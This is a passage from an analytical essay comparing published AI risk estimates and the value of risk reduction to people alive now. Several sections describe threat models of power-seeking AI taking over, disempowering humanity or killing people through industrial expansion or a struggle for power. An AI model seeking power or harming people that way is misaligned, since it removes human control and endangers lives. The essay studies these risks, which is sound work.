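But some precautions would reduce deaths without keeping people in control. If the developer trained the model to spare human life whatever else it did, the chance of mass death might fall to nearly zero while the chance of a takeover stayed at 1%. As long as nobody lost much property, almost no catastrophic risk would remain under SB 53, though the EU Code would still require the developer to assess the 1% chance of a takeover. Such training would move probability from extinction to custody, as discussed earlier, and is well worth doing for the sake of people alive now. Moving probability from custody to a good future might not reduce catastrophic risk under SB 53 at all.

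The state laws' other weakness is that they treat extinction like any other event above the threshold. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills all eight billion both qualify, although the second kills about 157 million times as many. Even someone who doesn't count future generations could think this difference should matter. SB 53 lets developers set several levels of dangerous capability in their frameworks, so a company could reserve its strictest precautions for models that might kill everyone, but the law doesn't require this.

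From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers, but this requirement does not extend to the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The federal Act treats extinction as a separate category, but it requires the government only to assess that risk, in a report to Congress every ten years. The Act's requirements for emergency plans and exercises apply to catastrophic incidents, in which some people survive.

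## What published AI risk estimates count

California and New York count deaths and damage, so their laws can fail to cover an AI takeover that hurts nobody. Most published forecasts of AI risk instead combine death and disempowerment in a single percentage, so people alive now can learn little from them about their own chance of dying. A few forecasters have given separate figures, which we can use to estimate how much of the combined risk is a risk of death.

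### One question about two outcomes

Some of the most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those contacted. The survey had three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw at most one.

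In the first version, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause such an outcome. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. In the second, respondents estimated how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI is to cause it. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. The third was the same as the first but covered only the next 100 years. Its median was 5% and its mean 14.4%.

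The second version produced higher answers than the first, though it should have produced lower ones, since losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster. The 2023 groups were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. A separate question, about the long-run impact of AI that outperforms people at every task, produced a mean of only 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, although that category is at least as broad. Grace and colleagues warn that when small changes in wording have large effects, even the average answer may be a poor guide. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

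The word "similarly" causes another difficulty, because disempowerment counts only if it is as permanent and severe as extinction. Comfortable custody is as permanent, but whether it is as severe depends on whose lives one counts, so respondents have to make a value judgement before they can give a number. The analyst in the earlier example, who gave extinction a 10% chance and custody a 20% chance, would answer 30% if she were a totalist. A colleague who shared her forecast but counted only people alive now might answer 10%, and they would seem to disagree about AI when they differed only about whose lives count.

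Grace and colleagues present the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", which leaves out disempowerment. Journalists also left it out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the 14.4% mean an "extinction risk", but adds that definitions of doom vary.

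AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news article, reports that about 10% of the researchers invited replied and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. On the first version of the question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

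These figures replace those from 2023, but they are older than their publication date suggests. They also probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

Later studies put the question to other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% beforehand. The audience was self-selected, and the organizers had added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded" to the question, so the gap between 50.5% and the researchers' 16.2% is weak evidence about who is right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models. The 10% figure matches the researchers' latest median, but it is hardly an independent estimate, because the models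 learned from human writing, quite possibly including reports of earlier surveys. Neither study separates death from disempowerment.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the risk into six claims about what will happen by 2070, which makes it much easier to see where the value judgement enters. He estimates the probability of each claim assuming that the earlier ones are true.

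1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
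4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith calls the figure unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

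The first five steps are a forecast and give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. The sixth is mostly a judgement about value. Carlsmith loosely follows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, and he says he hasn't thought much about this step. His doubts are that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to want similar things, or that the AI systems that took over might be conscious and happy, so that a future under their control would still have great value. He doesn't ask at this step whether people would survive, because on his definition that makes little difference.

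It makes a great deal of difference to people alive now. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own definition of existential catastrophe, so someone who cares about deaths can replace the 95% with d, the probability that most people die if AI permanently disempowers humanity:

chance that most people die = 0.054 × d.

Carlsmith's report doesn't give a value for d. He says AI systems could disempower people through destruction or even extinction, but might rely mainly on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Developers might also succeed in training systems not to harm people directly but leave the systems' tendency to seek power in place. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth step doesn't imply a value for d either. Carlsmith compares that amount to about six Hurricane Katrinas and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

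This substitution works only because Carlsmith considers disempowerment and how bad it would be in separate steps. An appendix shortens the argument to three steps, the last of which is that AI systems disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". The shorter version also comes to about 5%, but it combines the forecast and the value judgement into one probability, so a reader can't replace the value judgement without guessing at the forecast.

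### One forecast with several headline numbers

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published figures in 2023 from which we can work out a value for d. He had noticed that people confused the chance of dying with the chance of a bad future, so he gave separate answers:

- He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. This consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that those systems build.
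- He put the chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%. Takeover accounts for 11 points of this, and causes such as a more destructive war account for the other 9.
- He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years at 46%.

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. So outcomes in which most people survive account for 26 of the 46 percentage points.

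Christiano could truthfully have given 46%, 22%, 20% or 11% as his "P(doom)", the popular term for the probability of an AI disaster, depending on which outcomes count as doom. The 46% figure covers every irreversible loss, as Bostrom and Ord's definitions do, while the 11% figure covers only takeovers that kill most people.

Journalists and researchers tend to pass on the largest estimate. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* cites a 50% chance in its headline. The figure comes from a podcast on which Christiano was talking about doom in general. On the same podcast, he gave only a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover in which many or most people die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his 46% estimate alongside other people's without saying that it includes futures in which most people live.

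Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. He also calls the 9 points "extinction" when he adds up the 46%, though he had introduced them as the chance that most people die, an outcome survivors might recover from.

His figures also predate the AI systems of the last three years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quote suggests more urgency but includes no new percentage. Although the headline mentions extinction, he describes losing control, which most people might survive.

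### How many people a takeover would kill

In Christiano's forecast, 11 of the 22 percentage points for takeover involve the deaths of most people, so d is one half. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes on takeover deaths for Redwood Research reach a similar figure through more detailed reasoning. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems took effectively all power, about half the people now alive would die in expectation, and humans would have a 25% chance of going extinct. He calls the topic very speculative and his notes low-effort, but they are useful for showing which assumptions matter.

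The largest source of deaths in Greenblatt's estimate is industrial expansion. An AI that kept building could boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and everyone would die as a side effect unless it made some effort to keep them alive. He thinks that effort would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually control.

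He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people, either because it cared about them or because others would reward it for doing so. But a slight motive might not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed expensive. Rival AI systems in an industrial race might be unable to agree to hold back. Or the AI might never get round to something that mattered so little to it, as human organizations often neglect their smallest priorities. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a failure at about 20%, which gives

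0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and works. He then allows for the possibility that the AI cares a good deal more than slightly, or doesn't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

People might also die in the takeover itself. An AI that wasn't sure of winning would have more reason to kill potential opponents, and failed takeover attempts by other systems could kill many people first. But an AI might need human allies for a while and lose them if it killed too many people. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds a small chance that an AI would want people dead, perhaps because its training had left it with strange preferences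 about humans, which contributes a 4% chance of extinction.

Together these come to about 25% for extinction. In the remaining 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

A reader of the notes objected to the 85%. The reader argued that developers would have to get a good deal of alignment right to make an AI care about people at all, and that an AI aligned that well probably wouldn't take over. The reader put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. If we use 15% in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that a slight motive exists and works falls to 12%, and industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly 90% of takeovers.

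Slight concern for people also might not be enough for an AI to spare them. A billionth of the resources within reach might still be an entire galaxy. An AI that valued every star equally would give up that galaxy only if it cared more about sparing people than about whatever else it could do with a hundred billion stars. Greenblatt's argument is strongest if an AI values additional resources less as it gains more, or if it has a strong aversion to killing. Neither seems unlikely, but 85% is a lot of confidence to have about the motives of a system that doesn't exist yet.

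### Carlsmith's estimate with deaths in the last step

With Christiano's value of one half for d, the chance that most people die in a takeover of Carlsmith's kind by 2070 is

0.054 × 0.5 ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7%, compared with his original 5.1%. If we count only extinction and use Greenblatt's 25%, the result is 1.4%. If Greenblatt's critic is right and nearly 90% of takeovers kill most people, it is 4.9%, and the change of definition hardly matters.

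These results combine one person's forecast of takeover with another's forecast of deaths, so neither forecaster would necessarily accept them. Greenblatt's figure of one half may be too low for the takeovers Carlsmith considers. Carlsmith includes disempowerment by many competing AI systems, and Greenblatt thinks that slight concern for humans might fail to save them under some conditions, including competition. Carlsmith's takeovers also follow more than a trillion dollars of damage, which may make them deadlier than average.

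Carlsmith's inputs are also out of date, because in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new values for the six steps. If the last step is still 95%, the chance of disempowerment is more than 10.5%, and the chance that most people die is more than 5%.

Carlsmith's estimate for the first step now looks especially cautious. Researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is more than that step requires. Raising the probability of each of the first two steps to 95% and leaving the others unchanged puts the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 9.4% and the chance that most people die at 4.7%. This increase comes from a change in the forecast, unlike the decrease in the original estimate, which came only from replacing the last step.

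### Forecasts that count only deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the question of custody by asking about deaths. In late spring 2026, it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. In an earlier forecasting tournament, it had treated human extinction and the death of 10% of humanity as separate events.

Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article gives the results. The median AI expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, gave lower medians of 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. When the institute told participants to assume rapid AI progress, their estimates roughly doubled.

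The institute's question leaves out bloodless takeovers but includes many disasters in which AI never takes power. Participants mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation, and one thought that human decisions would probably play the main role even if AI contributed. A pandemic that killed a billion people would qualify even if civilization recovered within a decade, though it would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's or Ord's definition.

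Several prominent people gave much higher figures for extinction itself in September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary changes this to "this decade", which would end several years sooner. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calling 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more.

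Others gave even higher estimates. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Palisade Research, which interviewed Irving and Nanda, acknowledges that its interviewees are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

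### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The table lists the main estimates and what each one counts. It includes estimates from before 2025 for their definitions, not as a guide to current opinion.

| Whose estimate, and when | What it counts | Period or condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
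| The same survey | The same outcomes, from inability to control AI | No date | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| The same survey | The same outcomes, from AI advances | Next 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, as reported by Portfolio | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5% |
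| Carlsmith, May 2022 | The same | By 2070 | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | No date | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Death of most people, from takeover or other causes | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, 2025 | Expected share of living people who die | If AI takes over | About 50% |
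| The same | Human extinction | If AI takes over, within 300 years | About 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026, as reported by Insider.gr | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 0.3%, 2% and 5% |
| The institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Medians 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% |
| Hubinger, 2026, as reported by the Los Angeles Times | Human extinction | Next decade | More than 10% |
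| Irving, 2026 | Human extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The median researcher in 2023, Carlsmith in 2021 and the institute's median expert in 2026 all gave 5%, but they were estimating different things. The researchers' estimate may include custody and has no end date. Carlsmith's includes custody but covers only the period to 2070 and leaves out disasters that people cause with AI's help. The institute's includes those disasters but leaves out custody. Similarly, Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe over a century is much less alarming than Hubinger's 10% for extinction within a decade.

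We can compare figures across rows when one event includes the other. Hubinger gives more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade, which implies more than a 10% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The institute's median expert gives that second event 2%, so the two disagree by a factor of at least five. But we can't divide the institute's 5% by the 10% from AI Impacts' latest survey and conclude that half of AI catastrophes would kill a tenth of humanity, because different people answered, the questions were about different periods, and neither event includes the other.

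### From a probability to a share of people

None of the usual thresholds suits someone who counts only people alive now. Suppose one forecaster expects a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and another expects a 20% chance that it kills exactly half of humanity. In both forecasts, a randomly chosen person has a 10% chance of being killed by AI. But the first forecaster's probability of extinction is 10% and the second's is zero, while their answers to the institute's question would be 10% and 20%.

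What matters on the person-affecting view is the expected share of people killed. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each outcome by the share of people who die in it, and add up the results:

expected share killed = sum of (probability of outcome × share of people it kills).

Bostrom uses P(doom) in roughly this sense in his 2026 paper. On the total view, however, the forecast with a 10% chance of extinction is far worse than the one that leaves half of humanity alive, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

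Greenblatt's 50% is already the expected share of people killed if AI takes over, so we only have to multiply it by the probability of takeover. Takeover then kills an expected 11% of people using Christiano's 22%, and 2.7% using Carlsmith's original 5.4%. These figures match the earlier results for the chance that most people die, but only because Greenblatt's expected share and Christiano's value for d are both one half.

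The other published figures don't determine the expected share of humanity killed. Christiano gives a 20% chance that most people die. If "most" means barely more than half, and nobody dies in any other outcome, the expected share is 10%. If it means everyone, and just under half of humanity dies in every other outcome, the share is 60%. The institute's 5% by 2100 implies a share of 0.5% if every catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity, or 5% if every catastrophe kills everyone, before adding any deaths from smaller disasters. The survey median of 10% is compatible with no deaths, since respondents might expect only custody.

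Deaths are not the only harm. Let s be the share of people who die in a takeover, and h the fraction of their remaining life's value that the survivors lose. The total loss to people alive now is then

s + (1 − s) × h.

If half die and the survivors' years are worth 80% of free ones, the loss is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. At Christiano's 22% for takeover, the expected loss is about 13%, compared with 11% from deaths alone. The survivors would lose more if the AI kept them from living much longer. Greenblatt counts some fates as death even if the body survives, such as an AI rewiring people's brains until they are effectively different people. He also notes that some outcomes could be worse than death, and for those h would be greater than 1.

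The date of a catastrophe also matters, because people alive today would lose fewer years of life in a later one. The institute's median expert gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If we read those medians as one person's forecast, most of the risk falls after 2050, when someone who is 60 today would be over 84 and have few years left to lose. An expected share is therefore a reasonable measure for a catastrophe in the next decade or two, but for later ones it overstates the loss to people alive now unless we convert it into life-years.

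Greenblatt writes that, on typical worldviews, concluding that a takeover would kill 90% of people in expectation instead of 25% probably shouldn't change what someone does. That makes sense for a totalist, who thinks a takeover destroys most of the future's value in either case. For people alive now, the difference is more than five billion expected deaths. If deaths are the only harm counted, preventing a takeover does 3.6 times as much good at the higher figure.

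## What reducing the risk is worth to people alive now

People alive now can use a forecast of deaths to see how much they stand to lose. To judge whether a given way of reducing the risk is worth the money, we also need its cost per life or life-year saved, which we can compare with the cost of saving lives by other means, such as bednets against malaria.

### Lewis's estimate

Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, tried to work this out in 2018. He wanted to test the common belief that anyone who rejects the total view can ignore existential risk. There were 7.6 billion people alive, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years, so if everyone died at once they would lose 32.5 years each:

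7.6 billion × 32.5 = 247 billion life-years.

Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, from all causes, or 0.01% each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion a year would lower the risk by a hundredth of its level, from 1% to 0.99%. One year's spending then saves

0.0001 × 0.01 × 247 billion = 247,000 life-years,

at about $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers for his inputs and got about 330,000 life-years, which would make the cost about $3,000. But his headline figure is a mean of $9,200, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

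The mean is higher because the cost per life-year is very large when the money achieves little. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 life-years or 500,000. The two possible costs per life-year are $10,000 and $2,000, which average $6,000, but a funder who made the same bet many times would pay only about $3,300 per life-year. Lewis's $3,000 is therefore a better guide than his $9,200 for someone who wants to save as many life-years as possible.

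Both figures are far worse than the $100 or so per life-year that good global health charities achieve, but they are good by the standards of health spending in rich countries. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites Britain's official guideline of £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in good health, and the $50,000 that American researchers often use. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is a good buy on a person-affecting view but probably not the best one. He added that this matters to people who are unsure which view is right, because the work then has value on either view.

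### Why another estimate is 350 times lower

A later estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, which also counts only current lives, makes AI safety look much cheaper than bednets. Its author used Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, and a guess by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would lower the risk from AI by 1% of its level. The author assumed that the spending would have to continue for 30 years, at a total cost of $3 billion:

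$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375 per life.

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a life through global health programmes, such as handing out bednets, costs $4,500, or twelve times as much. We can compare this with Lewis's estimate by converting his to a cost per life over the whole century.

| | Lewis | Forum estimate | Effect on the cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
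| Risk this century | 1% (extinction from any cause) | 10% (existential catastrophe from AI) | 10 times lower |
| Cost of lowering the risk by 1% of its level | $100 billion | $3 billion | 33 times lower |
| People alive | 7.6 billion | 8 billion | 5% lower |
| Cost per life | About $132,000 | $375 | About 350 times lower |

Both estimates value the same people in the same way, so the entire difference comes from beliefs about how large the risk is and how easily money can reduce it.

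A higher risk alone can reverse Lewis's conclusion. Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies a risk of about 1% a year, a hundred times what Lewis assumed. With Lewis's other assumptions unchanged, the cost falls from about $4,000 per life-year to about $40, which is cheaper than bednets. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. That implies about $500 per life-year if every such catastrophe kills everyone, and about $5,000 if each kills exactly a tenth.

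The forum estimate's conclusion is more cautious than the $375 suggests: existential risk work and global health are within a factor of ten or a hundred of each other in cost-effectiveness. This caution is partly due to how much of the estimate is guesswork. For biological risk, a published model implied a cost of $104,000 per life, which the estimate lowered to $1,000 because the model was meant to be conservative and the work would also prevent smaller pandemics. One reader argued that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would do 10 to 100 times as much good as later money. If that is true of AI, later donors would pay $3,750 to $37,500 per life, and bednets would usually be the better choice.

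### What governments should pay

A donor choosing between charities wants the cheapest way to save a life anywhere. A government can justify spending more per life, since it already pays millions of dollars to save one of its own citizens through safer roads or cleaner air. Shulman and Thornley argue that by the government's standard, the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter.

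They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Taking Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, they get a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

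In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a set of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

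Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose unfavourable values for most of these inputs, and think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Their argument is less useful to someone choosing a charity. If the measures cost $400 billion and save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, each life costs $80,000, or $16,000 with the 0.5-point reduction. Americans could reasonably want their government to pay for these measures while donating their own money to bednets.

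*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, so a country could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for two decades if the money removed that risk entirely.

Jones then models less effective spending. In the baseline case, a 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million runs with different assumptions, the average optimum is 8.1%, though it is zero in a third of the runs. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified, which Gilson (2026), in an article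 for Stanford's business school, converts to more than $310 billion a year.

These recommendations are higher than the model's own inputs justify. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. In the baseline, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The life people have left after the decade is worth about 120 years of income in the model, so the reduction is worth only 0.4 years of GDP, about a quarter of its cost. The March 2025 draft seems to count one year of the cost and ten years of the benefit. If we count all ten years of the cost and keep Jones's other baseline values, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, optimal spending in the model would be about 8% of GDP a year.

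Jones's simpler point that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid even a small chance of death still holds. How much they should actually pay depends on how much the money would reduce that chance.

### Ageing, guesswork and missing outcomes

People alive now would lose fewer years of life in a later catastrophe. Lewis avoided this problem by calculating the effect of a single year's spending, but the forum estimate counts all eight billion people against a risk that extends over a hundred years.

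A simplified population shows how much this matters. Suppose everyone lives to exactly 80 and there are equally many people of every age, so that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If a catastrophe came after t years, their average loss, counting those who had already died as losing nothing, would be

(80 − t)² / 160 years.

The average loss per person alive today is 22.5 years of life for a catastrophe 20 years from now and 5.6 years for one 50 years from now. If the catastrophe were equally likely at any time in the century, the average would be about 10.7 years, roughly a quarter of the loss if it happened today. The forum's $375 per life is about $9 per life-year if the danger is immediate and $35 if it is spread over the century. At $4,500 per life, bednets cost about $75 per life-year if the children they save live another 60 years. With the danger spread over the century,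 AI safety therefore still looks cheaper, but by a factor of about two per life-year, compared with twelve per life.

Someone who expects the danger within the next decade can largely ignore this adjustment, because the average loss would still be about 35 years. Lewis also points out that a late catastrophe is still very bad on some person-affecting views, which count whoever is alive when it happens.

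The weakest inputs are the estimates of what the money achieves. In reply to the forum post *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*, one commenter said there was none, and that the only similar effort they knew of was a set of models from 2021. The commenter had also built a model comparing AI work with animal advocacy, and described its inputs as extremely made up.

Estimates from 2026 still have this problem. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low case of 830 life-years saved per researcher and a median case of 5 million. The median case assumes six times as many life-years at stake and divides the credit among a quarter as many researchers, which accounts for a factor of 24. The remaining factor of 250 comes from the assumed effect of the research, which is a 1% chance of a 1% reduction in risk in the low case and a 50% chance of a 5% reduction in the median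 case.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that one new safety researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The estimate assumes that each doubling of research effort lowers the risk by 5%, a figure based on a forum comment, and counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the 8 billion alive now and changing nothing else reduces it to about $450,000 a year, which is still more than most people could ever donate. The student later admitted attributing a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to forecasters who had said 25%, and warned that other inputs might be wrong too.

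A reader of that estimate objected that safety research might do harm, because some past work made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested assuming a 90% chance that doubling the effort lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 8% instead of 10%, so a small chance of harm doesn't matter much. If harm were as likely as benefit, the expected reduction would be zero, however much was spent.

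All these calculations also leave out disasters in which fewer people die. Including them would strengthen the case for some precautions, especially against pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley use that figure to calculate that lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, even if it did not reduce the risk of extinction.

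### When people survive the catastrophe

Lewis started from a risk of extinction, so the possibility of AI custody doesn't change his result. The forum estimate started from Ord's 10%, which includes catastrophes that people survive, but it treats every catastrophe as killing eight billion people. Shulman and Thornley also treat the 10% as the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion. For nuclear war, they replace Ord's existential risk of 0.1% with his 5% for a full-scale war, because most such wars would kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. They don't lower the AI figure to exclude catastrophes that most people would survive. If half of AI catastrophes left nearly everyone alive, their overall risk of 17% would fall to about 12.5%.

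The effect on cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a $3 billion programme lowers the existential risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points, as in the forum estimate, and people alive now have 320 billion life-years left. If every catastrophe it prevents would have killed everyone, the programme saves

0.001 × 320 billion = 320 million life-years, at about $9 each.

If people would have survived half of those catastrophes without any loss, it saves

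0.001 × 0.5 × 320 billion = 160 million life-years, at about $19 each.

The cost per life-year has doubled, and it would be ten times the original figure if only a tenth of the catastrophes were lethal. When the danger is also spread over the century, doubling raises the cost from $35 to $70 per life-year, almost the same as for bednets. The forum estimate's twelvefold advantage can therefore disappear even if Ord's 10% and the programme's effect on it stay the same.

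When less of the risk is lethal, the amount worth spending can fall much faster than the cost per life-year rises. In Jones's model with the ten-year cost corrected, a 5% risk justifies spending about 8% of GDP a year. If half of that risk comes from catastrophes that people would survive without loss, the lethal risk is 2.5%. That is barely above the level at which spending becomes worthwhile, so the model justifies only about 0.5% of GDP a year.

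Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of their 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk comes from AI. If all of it did, and people alive now would have survived half of the averted catastrophes unharmed, the benefit to Americans would fall from $646 billion to $323 billion, less than the measures' $400 billion cost. With the 0.5-point reduction they consider more realistic, the benefit would still far exceed the cost. AI work accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list, so most of their proposal doesn't depend on whether people would survive an AI catastrophe unharmed.

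"Without loss" is a strong condition. The next table assumes instead that a year in custody is worth 80% of a free one. It compares four imaginary projects, each costing $3 billion and changing the outcome in 0.1% of possible futures.

| What the project does | Cost per life-year if custody costs people nothing | If a year in custody is worth 80% of a free year |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents takeovers, half of them lethal | $19 | $16 |
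| Prevents only lethal takeovers | $9 | $9 |
| Turns lethal takeovers into custody | $9 | $12 |
| Prevents only custody | No life-years saved | $47 |

If powerlessness makes life somewhat worse, preventing custody is worth a fifth as much per dollar to people alive now as preventing a lethal takeover. If the custodian also withheld a cure for ageing, the two kinds of work could be worth about the same.

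In practice the two kinds of work overlap, since research that stops AI systems from seeking power protects people from both outcomes. The choice between them matters more for specialized projects. Keeping AI systems away from pathogens and weapons mainly prevents deaths, while rules against gradually handing governments and companies over to AI mainly protect human control.

### Which priorities change

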